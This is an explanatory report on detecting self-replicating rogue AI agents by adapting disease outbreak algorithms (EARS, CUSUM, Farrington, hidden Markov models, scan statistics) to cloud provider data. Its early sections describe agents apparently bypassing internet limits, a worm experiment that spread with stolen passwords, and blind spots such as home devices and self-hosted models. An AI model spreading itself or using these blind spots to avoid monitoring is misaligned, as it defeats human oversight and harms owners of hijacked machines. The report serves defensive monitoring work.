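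Services unrelated to AI monitoring sometimes hold useful records of agent activity. Urlquery.net checks web pages for security threats and keeps public records of its scans. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that AI agents may have requested, apparently to get around limits on their internet access. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have also traced likely agent posts to at least 14 public websites, though much of this is unconfirmed.

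Cable and colleagues plotted the scans by day, which is very close to a data stream for suspected agent activity. The plot doesn't measure replication, and they made it only afterwards. But the activity they found goes back to at least 6 March 2026, at least two months before the incidents others had reported. A daily count of the same records might have given some warning if someone had known which scans to count.

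### What the Toronto worm gave away

The Toronto experiment is one of the few sources of evidence about the traces a spreading agent leaves. Guan and colleagues describe three consistent patterns. Infected machines sent regular signals through unusual network channels, the worm installed its own login keys on the machines it took over, and it tried stolen passwords on one machine after another. A company could count the machines showing these patterns each day.

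The researchers warn against relying on these particular signs. They call them "artefacts of our proof-of-concept scope" because they gave the worm no means of hiding, such as encryption or self-altering code. An attacker could have the agent clean up the logs or imitate normal traffic with the same abilities it uses to break in.

A count based on what a replicator needs should stay useful longer than one based on its habits, because an agent can easily change its network channel but can't do without a model to run on, which requires a GPU, a smaller processor or somebody's API key. Mittelsteadt and colleagues make a similar point about reports of attacks. They give high priority to an agent's methods and tools, and low priority to internet addresses and file fingerprints, which it can change quickly. More durable signs are less distinctive, however, since millions of lawful programs also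 need a GPU or an API key.

### Where the records run out

Home devices and privately run open models are the two largest gaps in detection. A replicator running on the cheap devices that Zhou and Freeman tested would need no cloud server or access key, and few owners check what their television is running. The internet provider could see the device's traffic but would usually have no reason to suspect a language model. Decoys and complaints could still expose the device when it attacked someone else.

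A privately run open model leaves no record with any model company. The Toronto worm ran entirely on one, and Guan and colleagues chose this setup to show that even perfect controls at the model companies would not stop such a worm. If the hardware is rented, the cloud provider may notice something. If it belongs to the attacker, or to a victim with no monitoring, the only remaining evidence is what the agent does to other people's machines.

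These gaps matter because the kinds of replicator that go uncounted would also be the hardest to shut down. The company that could cancel a key also holds the logs that would reveal the copies using it, but nobody counts copies running on home devices.

### A proposal to pool the evidence

Every stream has a large blind spot, so the obvious remedy is to combine them. This idea goes back at least to a 2002 proposal for an internet disease control centre. In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues, led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a version for AI agents called "detection-in-depth", which covers AI-driven hacking in general, not only replication. They argue that no single organisation will see enough of an attack, so detection needs several layers.

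One layer is an agent identifier, a lasting digital credential that an agent shows to the services it uses. It would record who is responsible for the agent, what the agent may do and which other agent started it. A registry would issue and cancel the credentials. Under the proposal, identifiers would be introduced first in critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. A replicator on stolen machines is unlikely to register itself, so a count of identifiers would mostly cover lawful agents. Identifiers would still be useful, because a service could watch for a change in the ratio of identified to unidentified traffic.

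The credential has to be hard to forge. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek* describes scanners that pretend to be AI companies' web crawlers while they look for leaked passwords, so a count based on the names visitors give could not be trusted. Identifiers also work poorly when an agent uses an ordinary web browser, because its activity can look just like a person's.

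The report also calls for honeypots designed for agents, placed near things that a self-sustaining agent would need, such as GPU clusters, stores of cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. AI companies could add decoy files that look like model weights and trigger an alert when accessed. This seems the most promising of the proposals for detecting replication, because it targets the resources that copies need. But according to the report, nobody can yet reliably tell an agent acting on its own from one that a person controls.

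More sensors would produce more alerts, and security teams can't keep up with the ones they have. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed. They propose using AI to sort the alerts, which in one simulated exercise halved the number that people had to review. If a company counts only the alerts left after sorting, a new sorting tool could halve its count overnight while the number of attacks stayed the same, and an outbreak algorithm would have to allow for that.

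The last two proposals concern sharing information. A common alert standard would define terms such as "AI agent" and "degree of attack automation", and specify what a public warning must contain and how promptly it should appear. At present, companies often name a product without the version of the model, or say how much of an attack was automated without explaining how they measured it. An Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would collect signals from AI model companies, cloud providers and others around the world. It would be based on the Global Signal Exchange, which does this for online fraud and has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million. About 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisations receiving them.

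### What stands in the way of sharing

Privacy is a serious obstacle, because the most informative records include people's conversations with AI models. European data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, while investigators would like to keep a lot. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, because records of which agents start which others can reveal how a company's products work. A company may also fear for its reputation if a breach exposes what it shared, and some firms worry that sharing data with competitors would break competition law.

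Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that share data, and techniques for analysing that data without revealing it. With one of these techniques, a central body could learn that the same agent appears in several reports without learning which companies filed them. Such techniques add complexity, and few organisations use them yet. The report also recommends research into how little data would be enough for detection.

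Outbreak statistics may require quite little data from providers. The algorithm can use a daily count, such as 26 servers flagged by one provider on Tuesday, without details of who rented them or what they were running. A daily total reveals little about any customer, though it could still embarrass the provider. Investigators would need the full records only after an alarm, to find out what caused it.

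Totals are only useful if they keep measuring the same thing. If one provider counts hijacked accounts and another counts hijacked servers, an intruder who starts 50 servers from one account is one case for the first provider and 50 for the second. If the second provider joins the exchange in March, the combined total will jump even without an outbreak. The same copy might also be counted twice, as a stolen key by one company and as an attack on a decoy by another.

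A shared standard would reduce these problems, but an exchange could start without one. It could run the algorithm separately on each provider's figures and look for rises at several providers at about the same time. Each provider would then only have to keep its own definition consistent. The exchange would lose some sensitivity, because a small rise spread across many providers might not stand out in any one provider's figures.

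## How do outbreak algorithms decide that something has begun?

The main outbreak algorithms differ in how much history they use to estimate today's expected count and in whether they judge each day separately or add up evidence over several days. Both choices matter for detecting spreading agents because most of the data streams that could reveal them are new and the early signal is weak.

Suppose a cloud provider flags an average of 20 suspicious machines a day when nothing is spreading. If the flags are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. Now suppose a replicator adds one flag on day 0 and its daily additions double every two days. It adds 4 flags on day 4 and 16 on day 8.

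The simplest rule raises an alarm when the daily count exceeds a fixed limit, here 33.4 flags, which is three standard deviations above the average. (Earlier examples rounded the standard deviation to 4 and used a limit of 32.) The expected count is 31.3 on day 7 and 36 on day 8, so the alarm comes on day 8, when the replicator has produced 52 flags in total. Real counts vary around the expected ones, and the count on day 7 has about a one-in-three chance of already being over the limit. When nothing is spreading, the count exceeds the limit by chance about once a year.

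### Limits based on the past week

A fixed limit only works if the baseline is known. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) for places with little or no historical data. EARS was originally meant for temporary surveillance around events such as the Olympic Games (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, 2008). It later became a standard system, and it still suits data streams with little usable history. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* describes a Brazilian system that uses two EARS methods, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the older data.

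The first method, C1, compares today's count with the previous seven days:

C1(t) = (Y(t) − m(t)) / s(t)

Here Y(t) is the count on day t, and m(t) and s(t) are the average and standard deviation of the seven counts before it. C1 raises an alarm when the result is above 3. C2 uses the same formula and threshold but skips the two days before day t, so its average and standard deviation come from days t − 9 to t − 3.

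C3 adds up the C2 results for today and the two days before:

C3(t) = max(0, C2(t) − 1) + max(0, C2(t − 1) − 1) + max(0, C2(t − 2) − 1)

The "max" means that a day with a C2 value below 1 adds nothing. C3 raises an alarm above 2. A C2 value above 3 contributes more than 2 by itself, so C3 raises an alarm whenever C2 does, and also when C2 is moderately high for several days in a row. *Review of an Influenza Surveillance System, Beijing, People's Republic of China* reports that EARS labels C1 "mild", C2 "medium" and C3 "ultra", in order of increasing sensitivity.

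All three assume that the past week was normal and that today should resemble it. A provider could therefore start using them after about ten days of counting. But seven days give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and when that estimate is too low by chance, an ordinary day looks extreme. With independent, bell-shaped data, C1 and C2 would each exceed 3 on about one quiet day in 65, much more often than the fixed limit does.

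Weekends can also distort a seven-day baseline. A variant of C2 keeps separate series for weekdays and weekends, and the version in *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* also treats any standard deviation below 1 as 1. Otherwise, a small provider that had flagged nothing all week would have a standard deviation of zero, and the formula would not work. With the minimum of 1, four flags in one day would raise an alarm.

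### How early cases hide later ones

A moving baseline has a more serious weakness when an outbreak grows gradually. The first cases are too few to raise an alarm, so they become part of the baseline. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008) describes C2's two-day gap as a guard against this.

The gap helps, but some of the replicator's flags in the example still enter the C2 baseline. On day 8 the baseline runs from day −1 to day 5 and includes 17 of them. They raise the average from 20 to 22.4 and, because rising counts vary more than level ones, the standard deviation from about 4.5 to 5.1. This raises the limit from 33.4 to 37.7, above the expected count of 36, so C2 doesn't raise its alarm until day 9, after 75 flags from the replicator. C3 raises its alarm on day 8 because it adds up the moderately high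 values from days 6, 7 and 8.

C1 does much worse because its baseline always includes the previous day's count. Its limit is already 43.5 on day 8 and keeps rising almost as fast as the count. If each day's count matched its expected value, C1 wouldn't raise an alarm until about day 16, after roughly 870 flags from the replicator. Random variation would probably trigger it several days sooner, but a provider shouldn't have to rely on chance to detect an outbreak that doubles every two days.

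Steady exponential growth increases the numerator and denominator of C1 in proportion, so C1 levels off once the outbreak dominates the count. If the daily additions double every two days, C1 settles at about 3.1, barely above the threshold of 3. If they double every three days, it settles at 2.6 and reaches 3 only by chance. C2, which leaves a gap between the baseline and the current day, settles at about 7.5 in the two-day case, so the gap is well worth the slight loss of recent data.

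Even C2 can miss a count that rises by the same amount each day. Today's count is then six days' growth above the baseline average, and the standard deviation of the seven baseline counts is 2.16 days' growth. The ratio is 2.8, so C2 stays below its threshold however long the rise continues. If the daily count of infected machines grew as steadily as the Toronto worm did at first, it could climb for weeks without triggering C2, unless random variation pushed it over the threshold.

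An outbreak can also hide the next one by raising the alarm limit. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, ran C1 on weekly German reports of a type of *Salmonella*. C1 raised alarms during a 2011 outbreak from contaminated sprouts, but those cases then entered the baseline and pushed the limit so high that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak just afterwards. The same could happen if a company shut down one group of copies and a second group started spreading the following week. A sensible operator would remove confirmed outbreak cases from the baseline by hand.

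### Adding up small excesses

C1, C2 and the fixed limit each judge one day at a time. Four days that are each slightly too high produce no alarm, even though together they may be very unlikely. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the number of standard deviations by which today's count exceeds the baseline average. The algorithm subtracts a constant allowance, k, every day. On quiet days this pulls the total, S(t), down, but the "max" stops it from falling below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a negative total that would hide a later outbreak. The alarm goes off when S(t) rises above a threshold, h.

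With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the expected total in the example stays at zero until day 2. It reaches 0.5 on day 4, 1.3 on day 5 and 2.6 on day 6. On day 7 the count is 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline, so the total rises by 2.0, reaching 4.6, and the alarm goes off. By then the provider has flagged 36 of the replicator's machines, compared with 52 under the fixed limit.

The comparison is roughly fair because the two rules raise false alarms about equally often. For k = 0.5 and bell-shaped data, *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) lists a threshold of 3.892 for one false alarm every 300 periods on average, and 4.095 for one every 370. Very high daily counts are slightly more common in Poisson data than in bell-shaped data, so the actual interval between false alarms would be somewhat shorter.

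The CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of when the outbreak began, which is the day after the total was last at zero. In the example, this estimate is day 3, three days after the true start, but it could still help an investigator decide how far back to look in the logs.

The best value of k depends on the size of the rise the operator wants to detect. In its general form, the algorithm divides the probability of each day's count during an outbreak by its probability without one, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. For bell-shaped data, this gives the formula above, with k equal to half the expected rise. A k of 0.5 is therefore best for detecting a lasting rise of one standard deviation, which is 4.5 extra flags a day in the example. No other method with the same false alarm rate detects a rise of exactly that size sooner. But no single k is ideal for a replicator, because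 its additions keep growing. A CUSUM for Poisson counts designed to detect a doubling of the baseline, from 20 to 40, would subtract about 29 flags a day and would not start to build up until day 7.

An exponentially weighted moving average also uses several days of evidence, but it gives the most weight to the latest:

W(t) = λY(t) + (1 − λ)W(t − 1)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.2, today's count makes up a fifth of the average, yesterday's 16%, and the share shrinks by a fifth for each day further back. After the first few days, the limit is μ + Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where μ and σ are the baseline average and standard deviation, and L controls the false alarm rate. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limit in the example is 24.4. The average passes it on day 7, the same day as the CUSUM.

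| Day | Expected count | Replicator's flags so far | C2 limit | CUSUM (alarm above 4) | Weighted average (alarm above 24.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 1 | 33.4 | 0 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 4 | 33.4 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 11 | 34.0 | 0.5 | 21.7 |
| 5 | 25.7 | 17 | 34.5 | 1.3 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 28.0 | 25 | 35.2 | 2.6 | 23.6 |
| 7 | 31.3 | 36 | 36.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |
| 8 | 36.0 | 52 | 37.7 | 7.7 | 27.3 |
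| 9 | 42.6 | 75 | 40.0 | 12.2 | 30.4 |

Methods that accumulate evidence over many days, such as CUSUM, have little advantage when growth is fast, because most of the evidence arrives in the last two or three days. Their advantage is much larger when the count rises slightly and stays there. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of observations each method needs to detect a lasting rise. Its charts detect falls as well as rises, and its CUSUM uses an alarm threshold of h = 5.

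| Size of the lasting rise | Fixed limit | CUSUM | Weighted average (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

If the Toronto worm kept up its early pace of about 3.3 machines a day on a larger network and the provider flagged every machine, the rise would be about 0.7 standard deviations. A CUSUM would take 10 to 38 days to detect it, and a fixed limit would take 44 to 155 days. The fixed limit is slightly faster at detecting a sudden, large jump, such as an intruder starting 50 servers in one afternoon, so operators often run both methods on the same stream.

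The CUSUM and the weighted average both assume that the baseline is known and steady and that each day's count is independent of the others. Counts in real streams are often not independent, since a criminal campaign that raises the count on Monday will probably still be running on Tuesday. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM that should raise a false alarm every 200 days raises one every 38 when each day's deviation includes half of the previous day's.

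The usual remedy is to forecast each day's count and apply the CUSUM to the forecast errors. Fricker and colleagues fit a straight line to the most recent weeks, adjusting for the day of the week where needed. They subtract the forecast from today's count, divide the difference by its standard deviation and add the result to the running total. This removes predictable patterns, but the recent weeks may include the start of an outbreak, so early cases can again raise the forecast and hide the outbreak, though to a lesser degree.

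### Comparing this week with past years

Many diseases are seasonal, so a week of recent data can't show whether a rise in December is normal for that time of year. The Farrington method, published in 1996, instead uses several years of weekly counts. Salmon and colleagues report that it became the preferred method at European public health institutes, mainly because it needs no separate tuning for each disease. This is useful when an agency monitors many data streams. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) report in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* that England's public health agency was analysing more than 12,000 streams every day by 2019.

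The original method works as follows:

1. It collects the counts for the same time of year in past years. With three weeks on either side and five years of data, this gives 35 weeks.
2. It fits a trend to them, log μ(t) = α + βt, where μ(t) is the expected count in week t, α sets the overall level and β is the rate of growth. The variance is φμ(t), and φ is above 1 when the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution would allow.
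3. It gives less weight to weeks with unusually high counts, which may be old outbreaks, and fits the trend again. It drops the trend if the evidence for one is weak.
4. It calculates the expected count for the current week, μ₀, and an upper limit, U. It raises an alarm if the actual count is higher than U.

Low counts are lopsided, with a longer tail above the average than below it, so adding three standard deviations puts the limit slightly too low. Zareie and colleagues explain that raising the counts to the power 2/3 makes them nearly symmetrical. After converting back, the limit is:

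U = μ₀ × (1 + (2/3) × q × √(τ/μ₀))^(3/2)

Here q is the number of standard deviations, and τ is φ plus an allowance for uncertainty in the estimate of μ₀. For an average of 20, with q = 3 and τ = 1, the limit is 34.8 instead of 33.4. The expected count in the example still exceeds this limit on day 8.

The example sets τ to 1, but the number of flagged machines would probably vary more than that, because cases come in clumps when one intruder hijacks many servers. If the variance were twice the average, the fixed limit and the CUSUM would each raise the alarm one day later.

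The original method ignores most of each past year. The improved version, Farrington Flexible, uses every week except the most recent 26, which it leaves out so that a new outbreak doesn't raise the limit used to detect it. It divides the year into ten periods, each with its own level. It reduces the weight of a past week only if the count was very unusual. The original rule did this to too many ordinary high weeks, which made the data look steadier than they were.

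To compare streams of different sizes, the method calculates a score, (Y − μ₀)/(U − μ₀), where Y is the actual count. The score is 0 when the count is exactly as expected and 1 when it reaches the limit. An investigator with thirty alarms could start with the highest scores.

Weekly totals are too slow for detecting a fast replicator. Suppose the provider's reporting week starts on day 0. The first week's total would be about 165, above the average of 140 but below the limit of 177. The alarm would not be raised until the end of the second week, on day 13, after about 307 flags from the replicator. Noufaily and colleagues calculate a new seven-day total every day, which would bring the alarm forward to day 8.

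Farrington's method needs a long history, and that problem is harder to solve. Few providers can have five years of comparable counts of servers running language models, and because the method skips the latest 26 weeks, it can't use a stream that started three months ago. It assumes that past years are a good guide to the current year, and it is best at finding an unusual rise in a seasonal stream with a long record. It may be more useful for abuse complaints, which companies have collected for much longer than they have run AI agents.

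### Two hidden states

Another approach uses a hidden Markov model with two states, normal and outbreak, that can't be observed directly. Each state produces counts with its own average. The model uses the counts so far to estimate the probability that an outbreak is under way.

In this example, the daily count averages 20 in the normal state and 40 in the outbreak state. We also assume that an outbreak has a 1% chance of starting on any normal day and, once under way, a 90% chance of continuing to the next day. If yesterday's probability of an outbreak was p, today's probability before we look at today's count is 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p).

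The model then updates this probability using today's count, Y. It multiplies the odds of an outbreak by the Poisson probability of Y with an average of 40 divided by the probability with an average of 20. This ratio equals 2^Y × e^(−20), where e is about 2.718. It is close to 1 when the count is 29, so a higher count is evidence for an outbreak and a lower one is evidence against it. If each day's count equals its expected value, the probability of an outbreak is below 1% on day 6, 8% on day 7 and 93% on day 8.

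A probability is easier to act on than a CUSUM of 4.6. An operator could have an engineer look into anything above 50% and wake someone at night for anything above 95%. But the probability depends on assumptions about how often AI agents start spreading and how long such an outbreak lasts, and nobody knows either of these.

Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2009), in *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, built a version that uses the data to estimate the normal and outbreak averages and the chances of switching between the two states. They tested it on hepatitis A in Western Australia, which had about one case every five days. For each postcode, the model counted cases there and in neighbouring postcodes over a moving window of 7, 14 or 28 days. They gave the model only loose starting guesses and required the outbreak average to be higher than the normal one.

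This design suits streams that are nearly empty, such as attacks on decoy servers by likely AI agents, where a standard deviation from seven days means little. It assumes that the population at risk stays about the same size and that each state has a steady average. The second assumption fails when the number of new copies keeps doubling, but this does little harm because higher counts only make the outbreak state more likely. The model should detect a clear step from one level to another soonest, and could take longer to detect a slow rise because the counts could stay between the two levels for a long time.

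### When the provider sees only one machine in ten

The example has so far counted only flagged machines. If the provider flags one infected machine in ten, the 36 flags that led to the CUSUM alarm represent about 360 infected machines. The replicator also has to infect ten machines a day before it produces one flag a day. Growing from one new infection a day to ten takes 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days, so the alarm on day 7 comes about two weeks after the first infection.

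Halving the share of infected machines that get flagged delays detection by about one doubling time, which is two days here, whichever method is used. Switching from the fixed limit to the CUSUM saves one day. Doubling the share would therefore help more than switching, provided the number of innocent machines flagged stayed the same. If that number also doubled, the standard deviation would rise by about 40%, and half of the two-day gain would be lost.

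The calculations work in time steps, so they apply equally to hours. If a stream averages 20 flags an hour and a replicator adds flags in numbers that double every two hours, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after seven hours.

### Looking for clusters

All the methods so far can work from a single total, but an outbreak usually starts in one place. Suppose the 20 daily flags come from ten providers, averaging two each. If each provider sets its alarm at nine flags, the ten together will raise about one false alarm a year. When the replicator stays with one provider, the expected count there reaches 10 on day 6, two days before the combined total passes its fixed limit. If it instead spreads evenly over all ten, no provider's expected count reaches nine until day 13.

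The operator would have to guess in advance how to divide the data, and trying every possible grouping would produce many false alarms. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) solved this problem for emergency department visits in New York City with a method that checks a huge number of overlapping groups and corrects for having checked so many.

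Each group is a cylinder. Its base is a circle on the map, with a radius of up to 5 kilometres in New York, and its height is a period of one to seven days ending today. For each cylinder, the method calculates how many cases to expect from the last 30 days of data. If an area had 10% of the month's cases and the whole city had 30 cases today, the area should have had three of them today. The expected number for the cylinder, μ, is the sum over all its areas and days. The method then compares μ with the actual number, c, using a likelihood ratio:

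(c/μ)^c × ((C − c)/(C − μ))^(C − c)

C is the total number of cases in the city over the 30 days. The ratio is large when a cylinder has more cases than expected and the excess would be hard to explain by chance. The method picks the cylinder with the highest ratio.

To judge whether the ratio is high enough for an alarm, the computer shuffles the dates among the cases 999 times and repeats the whole search each time. Shuffling keeps the number of cases in each area and on each day but breaks up any real cluster. If the actual data produce a higher ratio than all 999 shuffled sets, a result like this would occur by chance about 1 time in 1,000. A shortcut can produce too many alarms. When Kulldorff and colleagues used each area's count from a week earlier as the expected number, they got at least one "significant" cluster on every day of the year.

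The scan assumes that each area's share of the cases stays the same from day to day, but the total can vary. A rise in flags at every provider at once would therefore not set it off, even if the cause were a real outbreak. It finds local outbreaks soonest, and Kulldorff and colleagues recommend running it alongside methods that track the total.

### What could replace distance on a map?

Kulldorff and colleagues suggest that the scan could be useful in other fields, including criminology and engineering. For AI agents, it would need a measure of closeness between machines other than physical distance, which does little to limit their spread, as Palisade's chain of copies across several countries showed.

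Providers are the simplest choice because each already has its own count. A cluster at one provider could mean that a replicator had found a weakness in that company's default settings. Providers have no natural neighbours, though. The scan could test each one separately, but there would be no good reason to combine Amazon with Microsoft and leave out Google.

Network connections come closer to the way an agent spreads. Two machines could count as neighbours if one accepts logins from the other, since an agent with stolen passwords could move between them. The resulting clusters would be irregular in shape, and a circular scan can miss them. *A flexibly shaped space-time scan statistic for disease outbreak detection and monitoring* (Takahashi, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2008) describes a scan for irregular shapes. *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak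 detection* (Costa and Kulldorff, 2014) describes a way to build clusters along a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The lines might follow roads on a map. For agents, they could follow login permissions within a company, although an outside exchange would rarely have access to those.

Software version might be the most useful substitute. Neighbouring versions of a program often share flaws, so the scan can use their order. Defenders would also learn what to fix from a cluster among machines running versions 4.0 to 4.2, which they might not from a cluster at one provider. Scanning by version would work best for a replicator that keeps using the same flaw, because an agent that finds a different way into each machine would leave cases scattered across many programs.

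An agent like that might still use the same model and harness everywhere, and the newer decoys from Pasquini and colleagues can often identify both. A provider could therefore run one scan by network, one by software version and one by model. Each scan adds false alarms, so three scans that each produce one a year could produce three a year in total. The provider would have to raise the thresholds to bring the total back down.

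The scan is very sensitive to gaps in the data, whichever measure replaces distance. When Kulldorff and colleagues first ran it in New York, some hospitals sent incomplete records, which produced several highly significant clusters. When one hospital's cases are missing, the others account for a larger share of the day's total than usual. An exchange of AI incident data would have the same problem whenever a provider missed a day, so it would need to check who had reported before running the scan.

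## How well have these algorithms detected disease outbreaks?

Outbreak detection algorithms usually detect large, sudden outbreaks in simulations, but in working surveillance systems they have seldom been the first to detect a local outbreak. How well they detect small outbreaks depends heavily on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

Much of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers add invented cases to a data stream. Because the researchers know when each invented outbreak began, they can count every one that an algorithm misses. Records from working systems show what happened after an alarm, but they leave out any outbreak that nobody noticed.

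### Simulated outbreaks

Watkins and colleagues tested their hidden Markov model on 150 days of real hepatitis A reports from Western Australia, which contained 31 cases and no known outbreak. They simulated outbreaks among real household addresses and added them to the reports one at a time. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it raised false alarms on about 5% of days without an outbreak, then repeated the test at about 1%. The table gives the results for 64 small outbreaks, which averaged eight cases each. (The negative binomial CUSUM is a CUSUM for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows.)

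| Algorithm | Outbreaks detected with false alarms on about 5% of days | Outbreaks detected with false alarms on about 1% of days | Average delay at 1%, for outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 85.9% | 10.9% | 3.0 days |
| C3 | 96.9% | 26.6% | 4.3 days |
| Negative binomial CUSUM, 14 days of data | 96.9% | 75.0% | 5.6 days |
| Hidden Markov model, 14 days of data | 100% | 93.8% | 7.3 days |

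C2's score of 10.9% is about what random alarms would achieve. An alarm on any day of an outbreak counted as a detection, and these outbreaks typically lasted two weeks or more. An algorithm that raised alarms at random on 0.8% of days, C2's rate in the stricter test, would detect about 11% of two-week outbreaks. At a rate of 5%, random alarms would detect about half of them, so the high scores in the first column are also less impressive than they look.

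The short baseline doesn't fully explain C2's sharp drop in detection, because a negative binomial CUSUM that also used only seven days of data still detected 61% of the outbreaks in the stricter test. When the outbreaks were larger, averaging 16 cases, and more tightly clustered, C2 still detected only 20.4% of them at the lower false alarm rate, compared with 92.5% at the higher one. The 14-day hidden Markov model detected about 98% at both rates.

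The hidden Markov model may have succeeded partly because it used cases in neighbouring postcodes, which the other algorithms did not. However, with false alarms on about 5% of days, it took an average of five days to detect a small outbreak, compared with three for C3. A delay of a few days matters little for hepatitis A, which takes about four weeks to cause symptoms. A real system would be slower, because the simulation assumed that every case entered the data on the day the patient fell ill.

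Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, tested a much wider range of outbreaks. Syndromic surveillance counts symptoms or complaints, such as vomiting, without waiting for a diagnosis. The researchers added 310 artificial outbreaks, which differed in size, length and shape, to real daily counts from nine emergency departments in and around Seattle. They started each outbreak on 183 different dates in 2004, and set every algorithm to raise one alarm per 100 days on counts with no added outbreak.

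Under these conditions C1 detected 34% of the outbreaks, C3 36% and C2 39%. Two weighted averages detected 41% and 45%. A regression that used three years of data and adjusted for weekdays, months and holidays detected the most, 54%.

The size of the baseline affected detection more than the choice of method did. The regression detected 85% of outbreaks in a stream that averaged two visits a day, but only 28% in one that averaged 60. In a stream of 35 visits a day for flu-like illness, it had an 84% chance of detecting 35 extra cases that arrived on one day. When the same number arrived over two days, the chance fell to between 55% and 74%. The regression detected a one-day rise of 20 cases less than half the time.

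Jackson and colleagues point out that an astute clinician, or an epidemiologist looking at a graph, would probably notice the surges that the algorithms caught reliably. The algorithms were least reliable with small and slowly growing outbreaks, which people most need help detecting.

The Solomon Islands' national system had similar trouble detecting outbreaks. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* reports that, in tests, the system's algorithm detected 12% of outbreaks that slightly increased clinic visits and 41% of those that increased them very greatly. Its false alarm rate was about 11%, which is high for an algorithm that misses so many outbreaks.

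Noufaily and colleagues compared algorithms to find which would best suit England's thousands of data streams. They designed 16 types of artificial stream to resemble the real ones, from rare conditions to common seasonal infections. They ran 100 seven-year simulations of each type and added an outbreak of about three weeks near the end of each simulation. One of the algorithms was RAMMIE, a regression method that England uses for daily data and that adjusts for weekdays and public holidays.

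Farrington Flexible raised false alarms on 1.9% of days, RAMMIE on 4.7%, C2 on 16.6% and C3 on 18.8%. Noufaily and colleagues considered the C2 and C3 rates too high for a multi-purpose system. The test may have put C2 and C3 at a disadvantage because it used seven-day totals. Consecutive totals share six days, so the totals in their short baselines differ little from each other, and an ordinary change can look extreme.

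RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than Farrington Flexible and missed fewer small ones. Farrington Flexible was more likely to keep raising the alarm every day once it had detected an outbreak. An operator who wants an early warning would prefer RAMMIE, while one with few investigators might choose Farrington Flexible. The ranking of the two algorithms hardly changed with outbreak size or the type of stream.

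Algorithms can miss much of an outbreak before they detect it. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* (Texier, Alldoji and colleagues, 2019) tested six common algorithms on simulated outbreaks of 10 to 100 cases, shaped like a real 12-day outbreak of norovirus, a stomach infection. The researchers added these outbreaks to artificial baselines of 1 to 30 cases a day, and ran the algorithms on 20 years of data for each combination of outbreak size and baseline. The algorithms detected between 72% and 89% of the outbreaks. The average delay was five to six and a half days, by which time an average of 41% to 56% of an outbreak's cases had already occurred.

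The researchers also tried combining the six algorithms' decisions. After training on five years of data with known outbreaks, the best combinations were right about 90% of the times they declared an outbreak day, compared with 51% for the best single algorithm. But they detected only about 65% of outbreaks, and about 60% of the cases had occurred by the time of detection. Combining the decisions mainly made the system less readily declare an outbreak. No provider could train such a combination to detect replicating agents without data from past outbreaks of them.

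The share of cases that occur before detection is harder to interpret for self-replicating agents. A norovirus outbreak on a ship ends when it runs out of people to infect or the voyage ends, so an alarm after half the cases still leaves the other half to come. Replicating agents might not stop that early, so the number of doublings before the alarm is a better measure of how much damage the delay allows.

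### Real outbreaks, tested in hindsight

Researchers can also run an algorithm over old records that contain real outbreaks. In the earlier of their two studies, Watkins and colleagues used daily reports of Ross River virus, a mosquito-borne infection, in Western Australia from 1991 to 2004. Two experienced epidemiologists separately marked the outbreaks on graphs of the counts, then resolved their differences to reach a final list of 15.

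C1 and C2 each detected eight of the 15 outbreaks when their false alarm rate was about 0.5% of days without an outbreak. This was again close to chance, because the outbreaks lasted about five months on average and random alarms at that rate would have hit roughly half of them. A negative binomial CUSUM with a 28-day baseline detected all 15, with a median delay of five days. When the researchers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the CUSUM still detected 14, but the median delay grew to 16.5 days.

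This is the most encouraging result from real outbreaks, but the conditions were favourable. There was only about one case every four days outside outbreaks, while the largest outbreak averaged more than eight cases a day. The epidemiologists also defined the outbreaks from the same counts that the algorithms used, so the test measured agreement with experts looking at a graph and could not include any outbreak that the experts could not see in the counts.

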